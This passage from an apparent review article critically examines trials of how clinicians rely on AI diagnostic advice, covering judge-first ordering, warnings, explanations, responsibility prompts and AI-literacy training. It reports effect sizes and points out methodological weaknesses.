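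The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of the judge-first order. The blocks always came in the same sequence, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results, though the steady accuracy of the initial answers suggests tiredness was not the main cause of the decline. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong, so the effect of the mismatch can't be separated from the effect of the wrong advice. The judge-first group encountered the mismatch while forming their own opinions, which might have shaken their confidence before they saw the AI's verdict.

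The breakdown was also extreme. The AI was right half of the time over the whole session, no better than chance, and wrong every time in the last block. Real systems may fail more subtly, or only for some patients. Almost half of the participants had no professional experience, which may have made them more likely to defer to the AI, although adjusting for experience did not change the main results.

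### Judging first with a language model

In a trial with a much better AI, the order again made little difference. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 2026) studied 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. For each, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps.

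The trial followed up the one by Goh and colleagues, in which access to GPT-4 hardly improved doctors' scores, and used the same vignettes. This time the researchers gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for working with a doctor. The model analysed the case, set its conclusions beside the doctor's, pointed out agreements and disagreements, and criticised each diagnosis. Twenty-seven doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical websites, then gave the AI their answers and revised or kept them.

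Doctors averaged 85% when they saw the AI first and 82% when they judged first. Before seeing the AI, the judge-first doctors averaged 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance, as the confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points.

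The AI-first doctors scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 16). These parts of the answer would affect a patient's care, but this was one of several secondary outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated.

Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's advice or report separate scores for cases in which it was wrong. The trial therefore shows how the order affected overall performance with a good AI, but not whether judging first reduced over-reliance. The nearest evidence is that after the judge-first doctors saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, usually by one point out of four.

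### When the AI copies the doctor

The researchers had worried about anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They cite the veterinary study by Fogliato and colleagues as evidence that radiologists anchor on an AI's findings. In their own trial, they found that the doctor's answer could also anchor the AI's.

The AI was instructed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but the doctor had pasted in both together. When the researchers noticed signs of copying, they compared the AI's analyses with doctors' initial answers in a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list of diagnoses included all three of a doctor's suggestions 48% of the time when it had been given that doctor's answers, and 3% of the time when it had not been given any doctor's answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

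When the AI sees the doctor's answer before analyzing the case, its advice partly repeats her own opinion, though she thinks she is getting a second one. If she has missed a diagnosis, the AI is less likely to suggest it, and its agreement may make her more confident in a mistake. Experiments with prewritten advice, such as the heart-sound study, can't detect this problem because the advice is the same whatever the doctor answers. Software can prevent the problem by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has finished its own analysis.

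The copying also makes the comparison between the two orders harder to interpret. The judge-first doctors may have received less useful advice, so their slightly lower score may not reflect how they used it. In about 10% of their cases, the AI did not show the intended comparison of the two analyses.

Six of the 43 doctors did not follow the judge-first procedure in every case; some pasted in the vignette without their answers. The judge-first doctors averaged 688 seconds per case and the AI-first doctors 631, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded the six, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or about 15% more time per case, and became statistically significant. In the veterinary study, by contrast, judging first took no longer.

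### Skin diagnosis by doctors and lay people

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, is the largest comparison of the two orders. It tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people on 12 photographs each. The lay people decided whether a mole was harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The physicians had the much harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without any medical history. The AI was right in ten of the lay people's 12 cases and in about 79% of the physicians' cases.

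Judging first usually means making two decisions instead of one, so any benefit might come from deciding twice. Xu and colleagues therefore had everyone decide twice. In the judge-first order, participants diagnosed each image alone and then again with the AI's advice. In the AI-first order, they diagnosed each image with the advice and were then asked to reconsider with the advice hidden.

Once both groups had seen the advice and decided twice, the order made almost no difference to accuracy. Among lay people, the judge-first group was half a percentage point more accurate. Among physicians, it was two points less accurate, with a confidence interval from nine points less accurate to five points more accurate.

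The reports of greater deference in the AI-first order rest on a different measure. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were wrong every time the AI was wrong. The share of lay people who met this definition was about eight percentage points higher in the AI-first order. The researchers tested the difference separately for four types of AI explanation and found no significant results. But all four differences were in the same direction and of similar size, and a rough combination of their p-values suggests that the increase was real. The same calculation for physicians gives weaker evidence (a p-value of about 0.08).

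The measure also works badly for physicians. Without the AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right for only 11.5% of images. The AI was usually wrong on two or three of a physician's 12 images. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would have a 69% to 78% chance of getting all of those two or three wrong, and so of being counted as deferential. Lay people had an easier task and were right about 70% of the time, so this would happen to only about 9% of them.

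Descriptions of this finding vary in strength. The 2025 preprint's abstract says that showing the AI's suggestions first "led to worse outcomes" for both groups when those suggestions were wrong. The abstract of the published version, as listed by Stanford, says only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news article, nevertheless reports that clinicians became noticeably more likely to defer when the AI came first. Zewe's account for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, suggests that making users offer a diagnosis before they see the AI's might be more effective. That proposal has some support in the data on lay people but little in the data on physicians.

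### How explanations changed reliance

Xu and colleagues also varied what accompanied the AI's diagnosis. Some participants saw only the diagnosis and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced the diagnosis, a set of similar images, or a short explanation written by a language model. The table shows the change in lay people's accuracy, in percentage points, with each kind of help.

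| Type of help | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers gave the language model the AI's answer, even when it was incorrect, and told it to explain that answer from the image. In one case, the AI had labelled a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, and the language model wrote that one half did not match the other. This was a plausible reason for a wrong conclusion, and a lay person had little means of rejecting it.

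Across all the images, written explanations still produced the largest gain, because the AI was right five times out of six. By the earlier break-even reasoning, they would help more than a diagnosis alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

Physicians improved with every kind of help. The share of images for which their first choice was right rose by an average of 21.5 points, from 11.5% to about 33%. The gain was largest with the bare diagnosis (25.8 points) and smallest with a written explanation (17.7 points), but that difference was not statistically significant (DHInsights, *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, 2026). Written explanations seemed to help physicians know when they were right, as the correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without AI.

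Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, but they had very little accuracy to lose, since they got only about one image in nine right when working alone. Wrong advice lowers accuracy only when it replaces a right answer. A physician who would have named the wrong disease and instead copied the AI's wrong disease would not change the score. The result is therefore weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that expertise, which Columbia DBMI calls a "firewall", protected the physicians.

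The researchers tried to rule out differences in difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who were more likely than the physicians to meet the definition of deferential. This suggests that experience helps, though the comparison relies on the same flawed measure. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, the radiologists were doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

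Xu and colleagues also found that deferential lay people were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice (65.8% against 72.5%). They infer that those who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Part of the accuracy gap follows from how the deferential group was defined, because people who were already wrong on the two images where the AI gave bad advice were more likely to be placed in it. The gap is less than one image in 12, so those two images could account for all of it.

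### What a first judgement reveals

Judging first leaves a record of how the AI's advice changed clinicians' decisions, even if it does not improve those decisions. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) uses this record to show a very different problem from the one in the heart-sound study. Twenty-two endoscopists from four countries watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They judged whether each video showed cancer or its precursors, with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas.

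The study used 96 videos in two blocks. The endoscopists judged one block without AI first and the other with AI first. The published counts of changed decisions add up to 47 videos per endoscopist, so they seem to cover only the block they judged without AI first.

| First judgement | AI's advice | Final judgement right | Final judgement wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 629 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 20 |
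| Wrong | Right | 86 | 154 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 79 |

The endoscopists gave a wrong final answer despite correct AI advice in 165 of the 1,034 decisions (16%). In 154 of these, they had started with a wrong answer and kept it. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct answer in only 20 decisions (1.9%). Under-reliance accounted for about eight times as many errors as over-reliance.

Relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance, described earlier, correct for how often each kind of disagreement arose. When the endoscopists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 50 of 70 cases, a relative self-reliance of 71%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they changed to the right answer in 86 of 240 cases, a relative AI reliance of 36%. Over-reliance was therefore 29% in the cases where it could occur. It produced few errors because such cases were rare, not because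 the endoscopists were especially good at resisting wrong advice.

Endoscopists changed 31 of the 710 initially correct diagnoses to incorrect ones (4.4%). The paper's abstract gives this figure as 9%, but 9% is the share of all changes (11 of 122) in which an endoscopist abandoned a correct diagnosis even though the advice was also correct.

Overall, the endoscopists were right in 69% of decisions before seeing the AI's advice and 74% afterwards. The AI was right in 85%. Roser and colleagues estimate that following it every time would have led to about 16% more correct assessments, but this figure includes only the errors that doing so would have prevented. The endoscopists would also have lost the 55 right answers they gave when the AI was wrong, so the net gain would have been 110 more correct decisions, or about 11%.

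Endoscopists who disregarded the AI often could not give a specific reason when asked, and said that its advice "did not feel right". The AI's highlighting sometimes stayed on the screen steadily for more than three seconds and sometimes came and went. It was steady in 82% of the changes from wrong to right but only 37.5% of the changes from right to wrong. Flickering may mean that the AI's answer is less certain, though there were too few harmful changes to be sure.

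Some people would have changed their minds on a second viewing without any advice. This was probably uncommon, since only 16 changes went against the AI and 106 went towards it. The study used recorded videos, and more than half showed cancer or its precursors, a far higher proportion than an endoscopist would see in practice, so the balance between over-reliance and under-reliance could be different in a clinic.

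In the block that endoscopists saw with AI first, removing the advice lowered their confidence but not their accuracy. They rewatched the same videos immediately, so they may have remembered what the AI had highlighted. Hiding the advice later doesn't restore an independent opinion. The AI-first participants in the skin study, whose accuracy also held up after the advice was removed, may have remembered it too.

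### Why the results disagree

Judging first did not significantly improve final accuracy among clinicians in any of the three trials that compared the two orders on it.

| Trial | Participants | AI's accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues | 48 doctors and final-year students | 90%, falling to 0% | No overall difference; AI-first ahead by 12.5 points in the last block |
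| Everett and colleagues | 70 doctors | 87% (average score) | AI-first ahead by 3 points, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 doctors | About 79% | AI-first ahead by 2 points, not significant |

The apparent conflict with the veterinary study comes partly from the choice of outcome. Fogliato and colleagues found that judging first reduced agreement with the AI. As the break-even calculation showed, less agreement need not raise accuracy when the AI is usually right. The small differences in the language-model and skin trials are compatible with this explanation, as is the increase in deference among lay people who saw the AI first.

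The heart-sound result is harder to reconcile with the others. In the last block, less agreement with the AI could only have helped, yet the judge-first group agreed with it more. One possible reason is that participants had been told the AI was 96% accurate, and nothing corrected that figure as the AI got worse. Everett and colleagues, by contrast, reminded doctors that the AI's output could contain errors and encouraged them to challenge it. This explanation remains a guess, because no trial has varied both the stated accuracy and whether participants judge before seeing the AI's advice.

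The tasks also gave clinicians different ways to check the advice. A verdict of "abnormal" on a heart sound came with no reasons, so a participant who doubted it could only listen again. A language model's analysis names diseases and lists evidence, which a doctor can compare with the patient's history. It can also include a disease that she hadn't thought of but recognises as right, and then her first answer matters less than her ability to judge a new one.

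Clinicians' confidence in their own skill probably matters too. Participants in the heart-sound study rated their ability at an average of 3 out of 5, and many abandoned correct answers. The endoscopists included specialists in the condition, and as a group they mostly kept their first answers, including the wrong ones. Recording a judgement first may protect it only if the clinician already has some confidence in it.

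In all these trials, as in the "update" design tested online, participants could revise their first answer freely. A stricter design could require a written reason for each change, but this would make wrong first answers harder to abandon as well as right ones. In the Barrett's study, changes towards the AI's answer corrected 86 diagnoses and made 20 correct ones wrong, so preventing all of these changes would have left the endoscopists with 66 fewer correct diagnoses.

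## Trials of warnings, explanations and assigned responsibility

The judge-first order requires clinicians to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Researchers have also tried less demanding measures at the time of the decision, such as a warning beside the advice, a rating of how much to trust it, an explanation, or a reminder of who is responsible. Clinicians can ignore any of these and accept the advice.

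Such measures can help by making clinicians think harder or by showing them which advice is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 of 100 cases. A banner reading "Check this advice carefully" in all 100 cases can help only in the first way, because it doesn't distinguish wrong advice from right. A red light that appears in eight of the ten wrong cases and five of the 90 right ones could help even a clinician who had stopped thinking, because she could go back to her own answer whenever she saw it. In the two wrong cases without a red light, a clinician who has learned to check may catch an error, but one who has learned to watch the light probably won't.

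### Warnings about AI errors

Trials of general warnings come closest to testing whether a message can make people think harder. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that used an invented disease so that no participant had relevant expertise. In the first, 175 university students played clinicians and diagnosed the disease by judging whether a tissue image had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them on 60 images and made systematic mistakes. One group had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third had read neither figure.

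The first two groups had the same information, but the students who read about errors were less inclined to follow wrong suggestions and less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later classified 25 images alone. A general warning about AI errors and biases reduced these repeated mistakes in the second experiment. In the third, people who received the warning still made more errors than people who had no AI.

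These results show that wording alone can make people more critical. But people could do this task well without the AI and lost little by distrusting it, so the experiments don't show whether a warning helps people tell good advice from bad.

A warning to radiologists had less effect. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), some radiologists watched a video about the pitfalls of AI before reading 15 mammograms, while others watched a positive video, a mixed one or none. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts, and radiologists tended to follow them whichever video they had seen. The project, which included a separate study of explanations, had 92 radiologists in seven groups, or about 13 per group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

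### A traffic light for each answer

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific kind of warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. A nudge changes how people see a choice but leaves them free to choose. The 72 participants were physicians trained to use AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes an earlier trial in which such training had not protected physicians from flawed ChatGPT advice.

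Each physician worked through six vignettes and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the recommendations were prewritten, so skill at prompting could not affect the results, and the supervised session was to last about 75 minutes.

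The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group also saw two cues on opening the panel that contained the recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that the model makes mistakes. The second was a numerical rating of the particular recommendation, with a coloured light. To produce it, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

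- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above the benchmark but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models had given 100%.

If the benchmark accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the package improved performance on these six vignettes, although the true gain could be quite small.

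The higher scores are much weaker evidence that the physicians thought harder. The red light was in effect a second opinion from other AI systems about which advice was wrong. A physician could have scored higher by dismissing every recommendation with a red light, without thinking any harder. But the light may also have prompted her to recheck the patient's history and find the error herself. A trial could help separate these explanations by showing another group the same number of red lights at random. If that group's scores also improved, extra scrutiny would be the likely reason.

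The trial also can't show which cue worked, because the treatment group received both. The benchmark accuracy was the same for every vignette, so it could change only a physician's general trust, perhaps in the wrong direction. In the heart-sound experiment, an advertised accuracy of 96% may have made participants doubt themselves instead of the failing AI. The light seems the more likely cause of the gain, since it could differ between good and bad advice. Confirming this would require a trial with a separate group for each cue.

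The abstract gives a single difference of 7.6 points for all six vignettes, without separate results for right and wrong advice. Many patterns would produce that difference. The table shows three invented patterns and what each would mean in a clinic where the AI was wrong in only 10% of cases.

| Change in score when advice is wrong | Change in score when advice is right | Average in the trial (half wrong) | Average in the clinic (10% wrong) |
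|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20 | −4.8 | +7.6 | −2.3 |
| +10.2 | +5 | +7.6 | +5.5 |

In the second row, the nudge makes physicians reject some good advice and would do harm in the clinic. In the third, most of the benefit comes from reducing under-reliance, because a reassuring light helps physicians accept good advice. The trial's main question was about uncritical acceptance of wrong advice, which can't be answered from a total score.

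Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than natural ones. GPT-5.1 was one of the three raters, so it rated its own advice after people had altered it. In a hospital it would rate its own unaltered mistakes, some of which the other two models might share. A wrong answer could then get a high rating, giving the physician more reason to accept it than if there were no light.

### Explanations that need interpreting

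An explanation also gives the clinician more information, but she has to work out whether it counts for or against the advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early test with clinicians, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, in which they randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's acute respiratory failure.

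Each clinician saw six vignettes with AI advice, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the biased models' heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the map could therefore see that the advice had a poor basis.

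Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Type of help | Standard model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | +2.9 | −11.3 |
| Advice and heat map | +4.4 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss from biased advice, which was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heat maps could therefore have removed more than half of the harm, but the study gives little reason to expect that much.

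Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heat map means. Many may not have known what to look for. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, about two-thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. In the maze experiments, by contrast, everyone knew that a path through a wall was wrong. A bright patch over a bone is a clue only to someone who knows that the model should have relied on the lungs and that models sometimes learn such shortcuts.

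Other studies of medical images have found similarly small effects. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heat map as well. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The radiologists in the study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues followed both correct and incorrect suggestions, whether they had no explanation, a heat map, or a heat map and a list of the image's attributes. They had to click to see the explanations.

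*Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* found that a heat map alone did not improve diagnosis, but a heat map shown with the AI's certainty raised accuracy by 2.8%. The AI's certainty also had the most influence on whether radiologists changed a diagnosis. They could use the certainty figure immediately but found the heat maps unintuitive at first. This is one more reason to suspect that the traffic light in the trial by Qazi and colleagues worked mainly by informing physicians.

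Explanations that are easier to follow can be more dangerous when the advice is wrong, as the written explanations of skin diagnoses were for lay people. Citations may pose the same danger for doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians gave 736 answers first without a language model and then with one. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also rated whether each source the model cited supported its answer.

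| Statistic | No supporting citation | Supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (wrong first answers corrected after right advice) | 34% | 77% |
| Relative self-reliance (right first answers kept after wrong advice) | 92% | 35% |

Physicians accepted the model's answer much more often when it came with a supporting citation, whether the answer was right or wrong. If citations caused the whole difference, they would correct 43 more answers per 100 cases in which the physician was wrong and the model right, and make 57 more answers wrong per 100 cases in which the physician was right and the model wrong. Citations would therefore help overall only if the first kind of case was at least a third more common than the second, as it probably would be with an accurate model.

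The comparison doesn't prove that citations had this effect, because the physicians decided which ones were supportive, and someone already persuaded by an answer may read its sources generously. Checking a reference feels like careful work, but physicians who judged that the source backed the model still gave up about two-thirds of their correct answers when the model was wrong. A designer who adds citations to encourage checking should measure both statistics.

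### Responsibility at the point of disagreement

Dratsch suggested after the mammography experiment that making users feel accountable might protect them. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested several versions of this idea with licensed physicians in China. They analysed 96 physicians, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes adapted from the national medical licensing examination.

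All four groups worked in the judge-first order. A physician entered a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the diagnoses agreed, the physician went on to the next case; if they differed, the physician could revise the first answer before submitting it. The groups differed in what they read about responsibility, according to the protocol the researchers filed with the clinical trial registry ISRCTN.

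| Group | What the physicians read | When | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing about responsibility | – | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | The clinician alone is responsible for the final diagnosis | Throughout | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | The clinician and the AI share responsibility equally | Throughout | 49.6% |
| Dynamic responsibility | Verify the information and take responsibility for the final decision | When their diagnosis differed from the AI's | 71.7% |

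Both the "dynamic responsibility structure" and the full-responsibility statement made physicians responsible for the final diagnosis. They differed mainly in timing and in the instruction to verify. Diagnostic accuracy in the dynamic responsibility group was 12.5 percentage points higher than in the control group (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or about one more correct diagnosis in every eight cases.

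The constant reminder of sole responsibility had no detectable effect. Physicians are normally responsible for their diagnoses, so they may have already assumed this. The equal-responsibility group did worse than the control group, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made people less careful, though they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. The patients were fictional, so no one faced real liability.

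Liu and Wu say only the responsibility structure differed between the groups. But according to the protocol, the dynamic group also saw the AI's confidence level, and no such display is mentioned for the others. If the AI was less confident when it was wrong, the dynamic group received a clue about which advice to reject as well as a prompt to think, as participants in the nudge trial did.

The secondary results fit the idea that information helped. Physicians in the dynamic group agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, so the prompt did not work by making them sceptical. They also reported a lower cognitive load, which would be surprising if they had been checking harder. The equal-responsibility group revised its diagnoses about as often as the dynamic group but scored 22 points lower. The dynamic group seems to have chosen its revisions better,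 and either a confidence level or a well-timed reminder to verify could have helped it do so.

Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right or separate the results for right and wrong advice. The improvement could therefore reflect less over-reliance, less under-reliance or both. The prompt also appeared only when the physician and the AI disagreed, so it could not help a physician who made the same mistake as the AI.

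The trial reports much better calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, in the dynamic group than in the control group. The absolute difference between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and correctness averaged 0.04 in the dynamic group and 0.15 in the control group, where lower is better. The calculation probably compares each physician's average confidence with her average accuracy. If it were done case by case, a figure of 0.04 would mean that physicians were almost certain of their right answers and had almost no confidence in their wrong ones, which is hard to believe of people who got 28% of the cases wrong. When averages are compared, a physician who was 70% confident in all ten answers and got seven right would be perfectly calibrated without knowing which three were wrong.

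Some features of the trial call for caution about the size of the gain. *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the registry entry, lists the session as about ten minutes long, which leaves less than a minute for each vignette once the final questionnaire is included. The researchers specified their outcomes before collecting data but registered the trial in a clinical registry only after it had finished, and the journal's editors advise readers to assess its claims with care. A replication that included the confidence level in every group would show whether the reminder itself helps.

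### Keeping the AI's answer on file

Responsibility can also depend on what a lawyer could later find in the patient's record. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* with six radiologists, excluding one who had not fully believed the cover story. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays, half from patients with lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

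The first session had no AI. In the other three, the experimenter read out a sham AI result for each of the 90 images, and 12 of these results were wrong. In one session, the radiologists believed that the AI's results would be kept on file, and in another, that they would be deleted. In the last session, the results would be kept, and a box also marked the suspicious region whenever the AI classified an image as abnormal.

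| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" (4 images) | Unneeded follow-up when the AI said "abnormal" (8 images) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Deleting the AI's result undid only a small part of the harm done by wrong advice. Radiologists who expected the result to stay on file followed it somewhat more often when it was wrong. The difference was significant for unnecessary follow-up (p = 0.03) but not for missed cancers (p = 0.13). With five radiologists and eight images, the significant difference amounts to about two readings out of 40.

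Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, although the four images in question had no boxes because the AI had called them normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes saved radiologists effort on other images and left them more attention for these four. But the session with boxes always came last, when everyone was reading the same X-rays for the fourth time, so the improvement may be due to practice.

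Deleting the result gives radiologists no new information and requires no extra thought. If it works, it does so by making disagreement with the AI less risky. When the result is kept, a radiologist who wrongly overrules the AI leaves evidence against herself, while one who agrees with it has some defense if she is wrong. If this explanation is right, more accountability can increase over-reliance when the record makes disagreement look riskier than agreement. The radiologists in the experiment faced no legal consequences, so the effect could be larger in practice.

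Health Education England has proposed recording clinicians' opinions before and after they see the AI's, but this record might therefore make clinicians reluctant to disagree with the AI. A hospital could keep the disagreements in a monitoring log outside the patient's file, though this would reassure radiologists only if they believed a court could not obtain the log.

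## Trials of training for clinicians who use AI

A warning beside the AI's advice appears while the clinician is deciding, but training must still affect her decisions months later, when nobody tells her that a case is a test. Courses on bias in diagnosis without AI had mixed results. Courses for clinicians who use AI mostly teach AI literacy instead of bias, and much of the evidence about them comes from studies with no untrained comparison group.

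### Trained physicians and flawed advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The trial was published in NEJM AI in 2026. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the training covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, also required hands-on practice.

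Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside the usual resources. Half of the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and the researchers thought trained doctors should be able to spot them. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers. The table gives the preprint's figures.

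| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the second group was sound. If the planted errors did not affect scores on the other three vignettes, the 14-point gap came entirely from the three with errors, where it was about 28 points. If physicians who never opened the recommendations were also unaffected, the gap on those three vignettes was about 40 points among physicians who did open them. Scores also varied more in the second group (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7), which would happen if some physicians rejected the bad advice and others accepted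 it.

But the gap includes both the harm that wrong advice did to the second group and the help that right advice would have given it. The same team's earlier trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, gives some idea of how large that help can be. Fifty-eight trained physicians worked through up to six vignettes, and averaged 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone. If the vignettes in the later trial were equally hard, physicians without AI would have scored far below the 73.3% averaged by the group with errors in half of its advice, so even that group was better off with AI. The later trial can't confirm this because it had no group without AI.

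The physicians also did not record a judgement before they could see the advice, so the trial can't show how many of them gave up a correct answer. Zwaan and her co-authors were responding to this trial when they wrote that wrong information from any source misleads doctors.

### What the trial leaves open

The result shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after 20 hours of AI literacy training, but it does not show that the training was useless. Patel, who writes a newsletter on healthcare innovation, goes further, describing the 14-point gap as a reduction "from AI exposure" and arguing that automation bias is a problem of neurobiology, not education.

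Both groups had the AI and the training, so the gap can't be the effect of using the AI, of the training, or of the training's failure. Measuring what the course achieved would require the same gap for physicians who had not taken it. If untrained physicians would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented almost half of the loss. If they would have lost 14, it did nothing, and if they would have lost only 8, it increased the loss, perhaps by giving physicians more confidence in the model. The published numbers are compatible with all three possibilities.

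The earlier trial could not show whether training contributed to the large gain from the language model, because every participant had taken the training. Even so, its abstract cites the gain as underscoring the "critical need for AI education". In the American trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 raised the scores of physicians without special training by only two points, whereas the trained physicians in Pakistan gained 27.5 after adjustment. Training may explain part of that difference. However, the Pakistani physicians had much more to gain from a good model, trained or not, because they scored 42.6% without AI, compared with 74% for the American physicians.

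The traffic-light trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, shows that trained physicians can still improve. But all of its participants had AI training too, so it doesn't show any more clearly what the training contributed.

A trial that could settle the question would randomly assign half of a group of untrained clinicians to the course. The rest would spend the same number of hours on another subject and take the AI course afterwards. Some weeks later, everyone would diagnose the same cases, with right advice on some, wrong advice on others and none on the rest. The researchers would randomly vary the advice given with each case, so that every case appeared in all three forms.

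They would then need to report the results for right and wrong advice separately. Suppose untrained physicians score 85% when the advice is right and 50% when it is wrong, and trained ones score 80% and 65%. The course has raised scores by 15 points when the advice is wrong and lowered them by five when it is right. By the break-even rule, it would improve results overall only with an AI that was right less than 75% of the time. A course that taught physicians to tell good advice from bad would raise their scores on wrong advice without lowering their scores on right advice.

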